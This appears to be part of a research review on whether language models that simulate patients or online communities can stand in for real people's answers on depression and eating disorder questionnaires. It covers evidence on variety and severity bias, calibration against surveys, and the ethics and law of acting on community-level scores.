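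A simulated patient can be convincing in conversation and still add little variety. Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *TalkDep*, built 12 depressed characters with the help of three clinical psychologists, giving each a life history, a few main symptoms and a way of speaking. Two other psychologists interviewed the characters and rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average for qualities such as naturalness and realistic symptoms. *The Average Patient* uses these characters as personas, along with 400 client descriptions from a counseling simulator called CACTUS. The following results are medians for seven models on the PHQ-9:

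| What the prompt contained | Variety, compared with real people at the same totals |
|---|---|
| A severity only | 16% |
| A severity and an invented biography | 23% |
| A severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| A CACTUS client description | 39% |
| A character by Wang and colleagues | 41% |
| Five real people's answer sheets from the intended severity range | 48% |

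The 400 client descriptions could carry up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently. But only 43% to 68% of a model's answer patterns for these clients were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people with the same total scores. The models evidently used little of what the descriptions contained. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering did not reliably do better, and none of the 52 combinations of model and prompt produced more than 57% of the variety in real people's answers. Even with the real answer sheets, the median model answered "not at all" to only 0.5% of the first eight questions, compared with 9.9% for real people.

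Giving models a patient's symptoms worked better than giving them only a severity level. The researchers gave models a real person's nine answers as background and interviewed the models with a fixed set of questions. Another model then filled in the PHQ-9 from the transcript. The interviews preserved half to two thirds of the variety in the original answers. When the models were given only a severity level, the simulated patients had all eight symptoms in at least 97.5% of interviews.

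This variety is useful for training clinicians, who need to meet patients with different symptoms. It does not help researchers measure an unfamiliar community, because it comes from the survey answers, which the model only puts into words. A researcher who already had members' answers would not need the model to produce them.

A screening tool trained on simulated patients can also make wrong predictions because those patients are too uniform. The researchers trained a statistical model on simulated forms to predict, from the first eight PHQ-9 answers, whether someone reports thoughts of death or self-harm. Among real people who scored 15 to 19 on those eight questions, the model predicted that 73% would report such thoughts, but only 38.5% did. Among those who scored 5 to 9, it predicted 0.4% and the true figure was 6.3%, so a tool like this would miss many people who have these thoughts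 but whose other symptoms are mild.

### Simulated eating disorder patients

The EDE-Q results follow the same pattern. *The Average Patient* compares models prompted to have eating disorder symptoms with 2,090 adults from Mexico's general population. Between 71% and 100% of the models' forms showed some degree of all 22 concerns, compared with 18% of the forms from people with the same total scores. The people's answers were also 2.7 to 5.5 times as varied as the models'. Differences in language and country may explain some of this, and probably few of the adults were patients.

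Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, had something rarer, five real patients with known scores. They took the patients from published case reports and left all the scores out of the prompts. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, wrote about eating situations as each patient and then completed the EDE-Q. Most combinations of model, patient and prompt had 50 runs. With the full case description in the prompt, the average scores over the six models were:

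| Patient | Published global score | Simulated global score | Simulated restraint | Simulated shape concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 5.31 | 5.27 | 5.48 |
| Bulimia after anorexia | 4.30 | 5.48 | 5.42 | 5.65 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 5.36 | 5.10 | 5.64 |
| Binge eating disorder | 3.49 | 4.98 | 3.44 | 5.61 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.92 | 4.67 | 5.32 |

The published scores span 2.61 points, while the simulated scores span only 0.56. The models were accurate only for the most severe patient, which means little because a model that scored every patient above 5 would also have been accurate for her. For the patient with purging disorder, the error was 1.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Haase and colleagues call this a "missing middle" because the models could portray a severe eating disorder or a healthy woman (with global scores of at most 0.27),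 but not a moderate case.

The subscale scores partly explain this. Restraint, which covers behavior such as following strict food rules, varied with the case, but shape and weight concern were near the maximum for everyone, as if every eating disorder involved extreme dissatisfaction with one's body. The models therefore also ranked the patients incorrectly. Four of the six scored the woman with a history of anorexia above the woman with the highest published score, apparently because the first woman's case description contained more dieting.

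The models gave consistent scores, which could be mistaken for accuracy. For five of the six, scores typically varied by 2% to 4% from run to run, and 30% of the questions received exactly the same answer in every run. Reducing the case description to a diagnosis, age, sex, body mass index and counts of behaviors made almost no difference, and the amount of detail explained 1% of the variation in scores. Extending the conversation made four of five models slightly less accurate.

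The simulated scores were, on average, higher than the published ones for all five patients. Chance variation in the patients' answers is unlikely to explain this. Each published score comes from one occasion, and a real patient might answer a little differently a week later, but that would make some simulated scores too high and others too low. Haase and colleagues had no actors or clinicians play the same cases, so we don't know whether people would exaggerate in the same way.

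### Gender and sexual orientation

In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (2025), Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues tested whether a patient's gender or sexual orientation changes a model's estimates of their questionnaire answers. They collected 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia and wrote four versions of each, with a male or female patient who lived with a male or female partner. GPT-4 read each version three times in the role of a clinical psychologist and estimated the patient's answers, whereas in the other studies the model answered as the patient.

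Neither gender nor orientation had a detectable effect on EDE-Q scores, which averaged 5.65 for men and 5.61 for women. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the scores were so close to the maximum of 6 that the model had little room to rate one group higher. The scores were also about 1.6 points above those of real patients in other studies, so models can overstate severity even when they are not playing the patient.

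On a quality-of-life questionnaire, GPT-4 gave the simulated men slightly worse mental health than the women, 12.8 against 15.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Schnepper and colleagues know of no evidence for such a difference in real patients and consider it a bias. The 2.3-point difference is just below the 3 to 9 points that usually count as meaningful to patients, and the statistical evidence for it is modest (p = 0.04).

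Schnepper and colleagues also tried MentaLLaMA, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to analyze text about mental health. It needed a separate prompt for every question, and its answers were too inconsistent to use. MentaLLaMA is the only fine-tuned model in any of these studies, but its results are weak evidence about community-aligned models because it was trained to analyze text rather than to write like a community, and it was based on an older model.

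### What may carry over to models trained on posts

The information budget also applies to community-aligned models, because it follows from the definition of entropy and doesn't depend on how a model was trained. In the later version of Chu and colleagues' study, the prompt contains only a question and instructions for the reply, so personas contribute 0 bits and all the variety must come from randomness in individual answers. If each of the five Weight Concerns Scale (WCS) answers had an entropy of 0.5 bits, the completed forms would have no more variety than six equally likely forms, though they represent a community of 84,760 users. Keeping only the most common answer to each question leaves one form.

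It is unknown whether a community-aligned model also answers like an average patient. Learning from thousands of different tweets might spread its answers over more options, but most of its training examples came from a general assistant, which might keep the answers concentrated on a few. Researchers could find out by comparing Llama-3's answer probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

The inflated severity seen in persona-prompted models may not carry over to community-aligned models, at least not in the same form. The patients that Haase and colleagues simulated had average weight concern scores of 5.2 to 5.7 out of 6, or roughly 90% of the maximum, whereas the pro-eating-disorder model scored 45 out of 100 on the WCS, a large gap even though the questions differ. Naming a diagnosis in the prompt may lead a model to answer from a stereotype, whereas none of the tweets used to train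 the pro-eating-disorder model mention anorexia or bulimia. The general assistant's usual way of answering could also have lowered that model's score. A community-aligned model's score could therefore be too high or too low, and we cannot tell which from the errors of prompted models.

Nobody has tested whether fine-tuning preserves real differences between groups better than prompting does. It might, because each model learns from its own group's words instead of from a label such as "low income". But the fine-tuned models all start from the same base model, and base models can answer very differently. Haase and colleagues gave four models the same questions about food and the EDE-Q, without any persona. The average EDE-Q score was 0.17 for GPT 5.4, 2.59 for Claude, 4.33 for DeepSeek and 5.45 for Gemini. If such differences survive fine-tuning, the same tweets could make a community appear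 low-risk with one base model and high-risk with another.

GPT 5.4's result in that test is also direct evidence that a model's writing can be inconsistent with its questionnaire answers. It scored 0 on 47 of 50 questionnaires, yet its accounts of eating included guilt and an urge to regain control the next morning. Three models that read only these accounts gave them an average EDE-Q score of 1.89.

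## Checking and correcting the model against members' own answers

The most direct way to check whether a model's score describes a community is to give its members the same questionnaire. Apparently nobody has published such a comparison for a community-aligned model. He et al. tried to survey the subreddits they had modeled, but moderators removed the survey. The closest evidence comes from studies of individuals, in which a system fills in a questionnaire based on one person's posts and researchers compare its answers with the person's own.

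### Predicting answers about eating

eRisk, an annual competition on detecting mental health risks from online posts, included this task for eating disorders from 2022 to 2024. The organizers collected the Reddit histories of people who had also answered 22 questions from the EDE-Q. Teams then predicted the answers of new users, from 0 to 6, by any method they liked. In 2024, for example, one team trained a small neural network and another used decision trees. Such systems classify a person's text, so they are neither persona-prompted nor community-aligned models.

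The latest results are in the report by Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues (2024), *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2024*. Teams had 74 users from earlier years to train on, and the test covered 18 new ones. The main measure of error for each user was:

mean absolute error = sum of |user's answer − predicted answer| ÷ number of questions

The organizers compared the systems with three methods that ignore the posts:

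| Method | Mean absolute error | Share of answers wrong | Error in global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system on each measure | 1.874 | 56.8% | 2.117 |
| Answer 6 to every question | 1.937 | 55.1% | 3.076 |
| Give the average answer to each question | 1.965 | 88.4% | 2.337 |
| Answer 0 to every question | 3.790 | 81.3% | 4.472 |

Answering 6 to every question gave an average error only 0.06 points higher than the best system's, and got at least as many answers exactly right as any system. This worked well because the group had severe symptoms, and more than two in five of their answers were a 6. The systems did better on the global score, but their typical error of 2.1 points is very large, given that the five real patients Haase and colleagues simulated differed by only 2.61 points from lowest to highest.

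The published errors also look slightly too low. An answer's distance from 0 and its distance from 6 always add up to 6, so the errors from always answering 0 and always answering 6 should too. They add up to 5.727, which is 21/22 of 6, as if the scoring had skipped one of the 22 questions but still divided by 22. Such a mistake would hardly affect the comparison between systems.

In 2023, teams had only 28 users to train on and 46 to predict. Merhbene, Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2023), in *BFH-AMI at eRisk@CLEF 2023*, represented each user by the 20 sentences closest in meaning to the questionnaire and trained a statistical model on them. On held-out training data, the model's error in the global score was 1.37, compared with 1.96 for giving the average answer. On the test users, its error rose to 3.17, higher than the 2.39 for the average answer. It also did worse than the average answer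 on every other measure except the share of exact matches.

Merhbene and colleagues suggest that the small training set, differences in data format or a programming error may explain the result. Another possible explanation is that they treated each answer as a separate example. Unless they kept all of a test person's answers out of the training data, they may have tested the model on people it had been trained on. The same mistake is possible with communities, so a fair test should use communities whose members' answers were all left out of training.

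Always answering 0 gives an error equal to the group's average answer, so that average was about 2.4 in 2023 and at least 3.8 in 2024. A method that gave everyone the same answers would have given the two groups the same score despite this difference.

### Predicting depression with newer models

*Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to eRisk data from 2020 and 2021 with much stronger language models than earlier work used. The data pair Reddit users' post histories with their own answers to the BDI-II, a depression questionnaire with 21 questions. Each question is scored from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 63. A total below 14 counts as minimal depression, 14 to 19 as mild, 20 to 28 as moderate and 29 or more as severe.

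The method uses only prompting. A language model reads the user's history in chunks and builds a summary of the person's habits, mood and writing style. For each question, the system finds the 25 most relevant posts. The model separates direct evidence, such as a post about not sleeping, from indirect evidence, such as a change in routine, and chooses the answer it predicts the user would give.

The best results put 40% of the 2020 users in the right severity band with GPT-5.2, and 52% of the 2021 users with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xu and colleagues also report how close the predicted totals were:

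closeness = (63 − |actual total − predicted total|) ÷ 63

Both results have a closeness of about 84%, which means that the predicted total was wrong by 10 points on average, more than the 6 points covered by the whole mild band.

It is unclear whether newer models have made the severity bands more accurate. The best older system, which relied on additional manual annotations, got 50% right in 2020 and 51% in 2021. The new method got 52.11% right in 2021, but it may not have been tested on the same people. Its score corresponds to 37 out of 71 users, while the older systems' percentages correspond to whole numbers of users out of 80.

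A small model with 8 billion parameters did almost as well as the largest ones, placing 36% and 45% of users in the right band. The prompting method mattered more than model size. With an earlier method, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed only 19% of the 2021 users correctly. Dropping the summary of the user from the new method cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on the 2020 users from 40% to 29%. Information about the person as a whole evidently helps, and a model trained on thousands of people's unsigned tweets lacks it.

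Most of the models favored answers of 0 and 1, and Xu and colleagues warn that the method may underestimate severe depression. Models told to play a patient instead reported too many symptoms. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on whether a model receives a label or a person's posts, so a correction designed for one method could make another method's scores less accurate.

### Agreement with experts

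Some studies compare a model's answers with an expert's judgment instead of the person's own answers. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* built personas from the histories of distressed Italian Reddit users. The personas' PHQ-9 scores correlated at up to 0.98 with a psychologist's symptom ratings. The scores were also stable, with a single-run reliability of 0.84 to 0.88. Agreement on the GAD-7 was weaker.

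The high correlation of 0.98 shows that the model and the psychologist rank people alike, but both may miss symptoms that someone never mentions online. If a user writes daily about panic attacks and never about losing her appetite, neither the persona nor the psychologist has much basis for scoring her appetite. Her own answer to that question would show whether their scores are right.

eRisk has also moved away from users' own answers. In 2025, it had teams interview twelve ChatGPT personas and estimate their depression, as Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*. Three clinicians agreed on the correct scores, since a persona has no questionnaire answers of its own. The best team's estimates were off by less than five points on average, about half the error that Xu and colleagues found for real people. But each persona's prompt already contained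 a target depression score, so a good estimate mainly shows that the persona expressed what its designers had specified.

eRisk's *Call for Participation* for 2026 lists three tasks, and none involves predicting a real user's questionnaire answers. According to CLEF's *eRisk*, a description of the competition by the conference that hosts it, one task uses personas fine-tuned on users' histories. That makes them technically closer to community-aligned models than the 2025 personas were. It would be useful to know whether such a persona answers as the users in its training data did.

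### Surveys, interviews and digital twins

Jiang and colleagues' CommunityLM is the closest anyone has come to checking community-aligned models against a survey. It tested whether the models could predict which party's supporters gave higher ratings in a US election survey, but this checks only the direction of a difference. If Democrats rated a politician 80 out of 100 on average and Republicans rated the same politician 20, models that gave 55 and 45 would count as correct, although both would be 25 points off. The survey respondents were also a sample of the public rather than the people who wrote the tweets used to train the models, so the comparison could not separate the models' errors from differences between partisans who tweet and those who don't.

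Another approach is to train the model directly on survey answers. In SubPOP (2025), Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distributions of answers from different groups. This addresses a weakness of training on posts, which contain no multiple-choice answers. But it requires existing survey data, and its success with demographic groups would not show that it works for an online community whose members have never answered a questionnaire.

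Hullman and colleagues count fine-tuning, better prompts and larger models among the repairs that researchers can make before collecting simulated answers. These repairs can make the answers more realistic, but researchers still don't know how much error remains for a new group.

The best results for individuals come from models that receive a lot of information about each person. Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. In a later test of digital twins, Toubia and colleagues recruited 2,058 people and reached 88% on behavioral economics experiments.

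If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a simulation that is 85% as accurate as they are gets 68% of the answers right. eRisk's measures don't adjust for people's inconsistency, so some of the systems' errors may come from it, though it is unlikely to explain most of a 10-point error.

These models are prompted with material that participants provided for research. An interviewer can ask about family, work and health, whereas someone's Reddit history may be mostly jokes and recipes. The 85% figure gives some reason for optimism about simulation in general, but it isn't an estimate of the error for a community that nobody has surveyed.

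### Why a good match elsewhere is not enough

Hullman and colleagues use the term "heuristic validation" for relying on a model because its answers matched people's in a related setting. They compare this with statistical calibration, in which researchers collect some human answers in the setting they care about and use them to correct the model.

One proposal, based on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, sets two conditions for safely replacing people with a model. One is that the questions and situations under study did not appear in the model's training data. Otherwise, the model may do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. It is hard to rule out that a published questionnaire like SWED was in the training data. Researchers rarely try, and only one of 53 studies in a recent review compared models with people on new scenarios.

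The other condition is that replacing human answers with the model's must not change the result of the analysis. A small average error does not guarantee this. Suppose a model's score is 5 points too high for a pro-eating-disorder forum and 5 points too low for a recovery forum. Its average error is zero, but it overstates the difference between the forums by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels from a language model were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

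Two findings suggest that a model's errors depend on the group. In one set of replications, models reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in studies of socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender. Another study found that models prompted with a group identity gave answers closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what its members say. If the same happens with eating disorders, a model could be least accurate for the communities that researchers most want to understand. An outside expert might also find its answers convincing because they match outsiders' expectations, even if members would answer differently.

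The second condition is therefore hard to establish without human answers from the setting in question. Hullman and colleagues conclude that heuristic validation is useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming claims about people. That seems right for screening, because anyone who acts on a score needs to know how wrong it might be.

Calibration's guarantees hold on average over many possible samples, so a particular small sample can still give a bad correction. The people surveyed must also represent the group, or the researchers must know how to reweight their answers. If only healthy members agree to take part, even a precise correction will move the score toward the healthy members' average instead of the whole group's.

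### Prediction-powered inference

One method of calibration is called prediction-powered inference. Researchers survey a random sample of people and have the model predict answers for both that sample and a much larger group. To estimate an average, they calculate:

corrected average = sample's real average − λ × (average prediction for the sample − average prediction for the larger group)

The number λ sets how much the model influences the estimate, with 0 meaning not at all. Researchers choose the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a model that predicts poorly gets little weight.

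Suppose that a forum has 10,000 members and a random 100 of them complete the Weight Concerns Scale (WCS), with an average of 42. A model predicts each member's score from that member's own posts. Its predictions average 50 for the 100 people surveyed and 46 for the other members. With λ = 1, the corrected average is:

42 − (50 − 46) = 38

The model overestimates the surveyed members' scores by 8 points, but this does not matter as long as it overestimates everyone else's by about as much. The correction is needed because the surveyed members seem to be 4 points more concerned about weight than the rest, which can easily happen by chance in a sample of 100. With λ = 0.5, the correction would be half as large and the estimate would be 40.

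The gain in precision depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with people's real answers. When the larger group is much bigger than the sample and λ has its best value, the result is as precise as a survey of this many people:

effective sample size = people surveyed ÷ (1 − correlation²)

| Correlation between predictions and real answers | What 100 surveyed people are worth |
|---|---|
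| 0.19 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

The first two correlations are the lowest and highest that Cipriani and colleagues found when they matched simulated respondents to real ones by age and gender. With predictions of that quality, a researcher would need between 4 and 14 fewer interviews per 100.

Published gains are about as small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. In another, adding predictions to 100 human answers from large social surveys increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. Better models may increase these gains, but people's answers also vary in ways that their background doesn't predict.

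Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers for a reliable correction would be "just as happy using human responses alone". Many probably would be, for a single survey with a gain of 14%. The method is more attractive when each human answer is very expensive to collect, as in a clinical interview.

### When every member gets the same answer

A community-aligned model of the kind that Chu and colleagues built has a more basic problem. It produces one score for the whole community, so its prediction is the same for every member. If that score is 45, the correction in the example becomes:

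42 − λ × (45 − 45) = 42

Within one community, the corrected average equals the average of the people surveyed, whatever the value of λ, so the model adds nothing to the survey. The corrected average would still be 42 if the model's score were 10 or 90.

The model's fifty replies to each question do not solve this. Researchers could assign different replies to different members at random, but a member who received "terrified" would be no more likely to be afraid than one who received "not afraid". The assigned replies would have zero correlation with members' own answers, so the best value of λ would also be zero. To be useful within a community, a model has to predict which members will have higher scores. A model that reads each member's history might do this, but it would have no information about members who never post.

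The model can still help across communities, because its score differs from one community to the next. Suppose researchers train models for 400 communities and survey members of 40 of them, chosen at random. The average WCS score in the surveyed communities is 36. Their models' scores average 30, compared with 27 for the other 360 models. With λ = 1, the estimated average for all 400 communities is 36 − (30 − 27) = 33.

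This corrects the average over many communities but not the score of any particular one. For that, researchers can use another calibration method that Hullman and colleagues describe, and fit a line to the surveyed communities:

members' average score = a + b × model's score + error

If a is 20 and b is 0.5, a model score of 45 gives a predicted average of 42.5 for the members. The error term matters as much as the prediction. If the surveyed communities typically lie 6 points from the line, the average in a new community could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 54, which is well to both sides of the common cut-off of 47. If b is close to zero, every community gets nearly the same prediction, so the models are of no use.

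The correction also applies only to communities like the ones surveyed. Moderators of a recovery forum may be more willing to allow a survey than moderators of a forum that promotes fasting. A correction based mostly on recovery forums could then be badly wrong for forums that promote fasting, because the same frightened language may come from people who are getting better on the first kind of forum and people who are getting worse on the second.

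### How many communities a test needs

Researchers who only want to rank communities can compare the order of the models' scores with the order of the members' average scores. For n communities without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of (difference in rank)² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

With only six communities, as in the eating disorder study, this correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The models' order can then differ from the members' order by at most two separate swaps of neighboring places, such as first with second and fifth with sixth. Of the 720 possible orders, 12 are at least this close to the members' order and another 12 are at least this close to its exact reverse, so chance would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, 3.3% of the time. A correlation of at least 0.83 in either direction, the next possible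 value down, would occur by chance 5.8% of the time.

A method could therefore be quite good and still fail a test with six communities. With 50, a correlation of about 0.28 would be statistically significant but would still mean a poor ranking. The precision of the estimate matters more than its significance. If researchers found a correlation of 0.6 in 50 communities, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.75. With 100 communities, it would run from about 0.45 to 0.72.

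Researchers also need to survey enough members of each community. The girls in the Australian study had a standard deviation of about 28 on the WCS. If an online community varies as much, the average score has a standard error of 6.3 points for 20 randomly chosen members and 2.8 points for 100. A survey of 20 members from each community could easily reverse the order of two communities whose true averages differ by 5 points, and researchers would then mistake the survey's error for the models'.

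### A study that could decide the matter

A convincing study would start from a list of at least 50 communities and choose at random from each of a few types. These should include communities that promote eating disorders, communities that support recovery, communities about ordinary dieting, and communities that have nothing to do with food. Researchers would train one model per community, record all the scores, and publish their predictions before surveying anyone.

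They would then fit the correction to members' answers from some of the communities and test it on the rest. Centaur's developers similarly tested their model, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments, on both new participants and entirely new experiments. Testing the correction on communities left out of the fitting corresponds to testing Centaur on new experiments.

The sample of members must include people who never post. An invitation posted in the forum would mostly reach active members, and moderators may delete it. It would be better if the platform invited a random selection of logged-in visitors, who could then decide whether to take part and whether to let researchers see their posts. Because silent members are usually the majority, researchers might deliberately invite equal numbers of both kinds and correct for this afterwards. Suppose that 10% of members post, and that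 the average WCS score is 50 among those surveyed who post and 30 among those who don't. The average for the whole community is:

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32

Without the weights, it would appear to be 40. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of calibration that allows for such unequal chances of selection, provided researchers know them. This version can't correct for invited members who refuse. If 25% of the members who post accept but only 2% of the silent ones do, the silent members who answer may be unlike those who don't.

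Researchers can also find silent members outside the platform. In Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026), *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, 1,146 German adults completed the PHQ-9 every month for six months while software recorded which websites and apps they used. A panel like this includes people who read a forum without writing in it, but it would have to be much larger to include enough readers of one particular eating disorder forum.

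The logs were not a good substitute for the questionnaire, since the statistical models that included online behavior explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in symptoms. On phones, people with more severe symptoms were more active at night and spent more time on social media, messaging and entertainment. On desktop computers, people with more physical symptoms of depression, such as fatigue, spent less time on news and shopping. Wang and colleagues point out that a study of one device could reach the opposite conclusion from a study of the other. Posts on a single platform similarly show only part of a person's behavior. If logs could predict eating disorder symptoms equally well, using them in prediction-powered inference would make a survey of 100 members as precise as a survey of 103 to 111 members without them.

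All participants would complete the full SWED, so that researchers could compare their average score and individual answers with the model's. Some would also have a clinical interview, because SWED alone can't establish how many members have a disorder. The cheapest way to estimate that number is to interview everyone who screens positive and a random share of those who screen negative. Suppose 30 of 100 members screen positive, and 12 of them have a disorder. The researchers also interview 14 of the 70 who screened negative and find one person with a disorder. Because they interviewed one in five of this group, that person represents five members. The estimated prevalence is then (12 + 5) ÷ 100, or 17%. The interviewers should not know the model's score for the community.

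One unexpected case among the negatives changes this estimate by five percentage points, so the estimate would be rough for a single community. Across 50 communities, the random errors would largely cancel out in the average, and researchers could see whether higher model scores go with higher prevalence. They could also add questions about what the community approves of, since a score may describe the community's norms better than it describes members' health.

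The fine-tuned models should also have to beat three simpler methods on the communities held back for testing. The first predicts the average of the surveyed communities for every community, which was surprisingly hard to beat in eRisk. The second has a language model rate the posts directly, and the third gives the questionnaire to the untuned model with only the community's name.

With 100 members in each of 50 communities, the study would require 5,000 questionnaires and, at the rates in the example, 2,200 interviews. Researchers who only want to rank communities by members' concern about weight could skip the interviews, which are by far the most expensive part. They would still need answers from members who don't post, because the communities may rank differently when only posters are counted than when all readers are.

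## Acting on a community's score

Nobody has run such a study, so anyone who acts on a community's score today accepts an error of unknown size. How much that matters depends on the action. Suppose that a score marks a community as harmful, and that p is the probability that this is correct. Acting on the score does more good than harm, on average, if:

p × benefit of acting on a harmful community > (1 − p) × harm of acting on a harmless one

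So p must exceed harm ÷ (harm + benefit). If reading a harmless forum wastes an hour of a moderator's time, and finding a harmful one is worth 19 such hours, p must exceed 5%. If closing a harmless support forum does four times as much harm as closing a harmful one does good, p must exceed 80%. In this example, a score that puts p between 5% and 80% justifies reading a forum but not closing it.

### Directing moderators

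Chu and colleagues suggest that their method could help platforms find harmful communities that evade moderation. If the score only decides which forums moderators read first, a false alarm wastes some staff time. A wrongly low score does more damage, because moderators don't read that forum and vulnerable users keep seeing its posts. Moderators could limit the damage by also reading a random sample of low-scoring forums. For this use, the ranking only has to find more harmful communities than a simpler method would.

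Bans and deletions need much stronger evidence, because mistakes harm innocent members. A platform that banned every community meeting all three yes-or-no criteria would have banned the keto community, although the keto model's published answers seem to meet only two. Chu and colleagues recommend that human moderators check the model's decisions, particularly when its confidence is low. But if a model gives the same wrong answer fifty times, its confidence will look high, so moderators need to check high-confidence decisions too. A moderator who deletes a post should also be able to name the rule that the post itself breaks.

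Chu and colleagues acknowledge that members who expect surveillance may censor themselves or leave, for example because they fear an involuntary intervention. This would harm support forums, which depend on trust, and distort later scores. If members learned to avoid certain subjects, their forum might look safer than before, and safer than a recovery forum where people still spoke openly.

### Targeting public health outreach

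Suppose a score correctly flags a forum of 10,000 members, 30% of whom are at risk of an eating disorder. Treating every member as at risk would be wrong for 7,000 of them. A better model could not reduce that number, because the community's score was already correct.

The harm to those 7,000 people depends on what the health service does. A link to a helpline at the top of the forum would do them almost no harm. A personal message telling them they may be ill could alarm them, and giving their names to a clinic would invade their privacy. Restricting their accounts would also cut off some of the 3,000 at-risk members from people who support them. Chu and colleagues cite research showing that even communities that promote eating disorders offer empathy and a sense of belonging, along with dangerous advice.

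The forum could instead invite members to take SWED privately. Suppose that "at risk" here means having a disorder, that everyone takes part, and that SWED is as accurate as it was in college-age women (a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.80). It would flag 2,160 of the 3,000 members with a disorder and 1,400 of the other 7,000. About 61% of the flagged members would have a disorder, compared with 30% of the whole forum. In practice many members would decline, but only members who had answered questions would receive a label.

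Outreach only to flagged forums can also miss most of the people who need it. If the platform has a million users and 3% of them are at risk, this forum contains only 3,000 of those 30,000 people.

People in a community with a wrongly low score may never learn that they missed out on help. Chu and colleagues point out that eating disorders have historically been under-diagnosed in African American and Hispanic adolescents, and that their models could learn this bias. A health service that divided its budget by score might repeat it. Prompted models that play patients tend to exaggerate symptoms, and nobody knows in which direction community-aligned models err. A health service could put up a link without surveying members, but before moving money between communities it would need answers from them, including those who never post.

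### Screening groups instead of individuals

Chu and colleagues object to tools that infer a person's mental illness from their posts, because the person has not consented. They argue that combining many users' posts avoids this problem because it diagnoses no individual, and that the result can still guide policy. They also point out that inaction does harm, because anorexia is one of the deadliest mental disorders.

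They also call it impractical and potentially unethical to screen members with an ordinary questionnaire. Such screening is difficult, as He and colleagues found when moderators removed their survey. But the ethical objection that Chu and colleagues describe is to inference without consent, and someone who agrees to complete a questionnaire has consented. The questions might still upset some people, but they could refuse to answer.

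Combining people's posts does not mean that they consented to their use. Chu and colleagues do not report asking the users whose tweets they used for permission, and they acknowledge that many of these users assumed they were anonymous when they wrote. The researchers anonymized the tweets before training, which helps hide who wrote them but gives the writers no say in how others use them.

A group's score also changes what others can infer about its members. Suppose an insurer thinks a stranger has a 5% chance of having an eating disorder. If it learns that she belongs to a community where 30% of members have one, it may treat her as six times as risky, even if she has never mentioned her health and joined only to support a friend. Chu and colleagues warn that advertisers could misuse their results. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that this kind of targeting can reduce people's autonomy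 and their control over their social identity, even when they remain anonymous. It proposes a group right to privacy in response.

An absolute right against such inferences would go too far, because night-shift workers, for example, could block a study of whether their hours make them ill. A group right also needs someone to exercise it. A subreddit has moderators who can negotiate with researchers or turn them away, but the users in the pro-eating-disorder community on Twitter may not know that researchers have put them in a group. Limits on what others may do with the score would protect them better.

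The method also creates models that can write harmful posts. Chu and colleagues' six models wrote 162,000 tweets for the tests of resemblance alone. The researchers say they will release their code only on request, to researchers with legitimate purposes, but they also say in a footnote to the same paper that the data and code are available on GitHub. Asking trained readers to rate a sample of posts instead would not create such a model.

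### Health inferences under data protection law

Data protection law mainly protects identifiable people, so a score for a group may fall outside it. RPC's *ICO updates its guidance on AI and data protection*, a law firm's summary of the UK regulator's guidance, explains that an inference is personal data only if someone can relate it to an identifiable person. A table that gives a community's score as 45.0 and names no members probably does not meet that test.

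The legal position changes when a platform applies the score to individual accounts. *UK ICO updates guidance on artificial intelligence and data protection*, an article on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the regulator's advice on "affinity groups", which an AI system creates by inference. Once an organization links such an inference to a specific person, data protection law applies "even if an individual's personal data is not part of your training dataset". The law would therefore protect a member who had never posted if a platform put a health warning on her account because of her community's score. The law also covers training a model on personal data, which could include tweets that are still traceable to their writers.

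Health information is "special category data", which has stricter rules. Under the regulator's earlier guidance, whether an inference fell into this category depended partly on how certain it was. In October 2024, the ICO's *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI* stated that the guidance no longer focuses on certainty, although the underlying policy had not changed. A platform that labeled members as ill therefore probably could not defend itself by saying that each label was only 30% likely to be true.

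### Describing a community in research

A researcher who describes a community as terrified of gaining weight affects its members even without taking any action against them, and other researchers may rely on the description. A fair sample of posts is enough to support a claim about what the posts express, but not a claim about what members feel.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested how well four persona-prompted models, including GPT-4, could answer questions as members of 16 groups in the United States. The groups included Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each group, the researchers collected 100 answers to each question from members, 100 from other people imitating them, and 100 from each model. In all, 3,200 people took part.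 One question was "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?", with the identity changed for each group.

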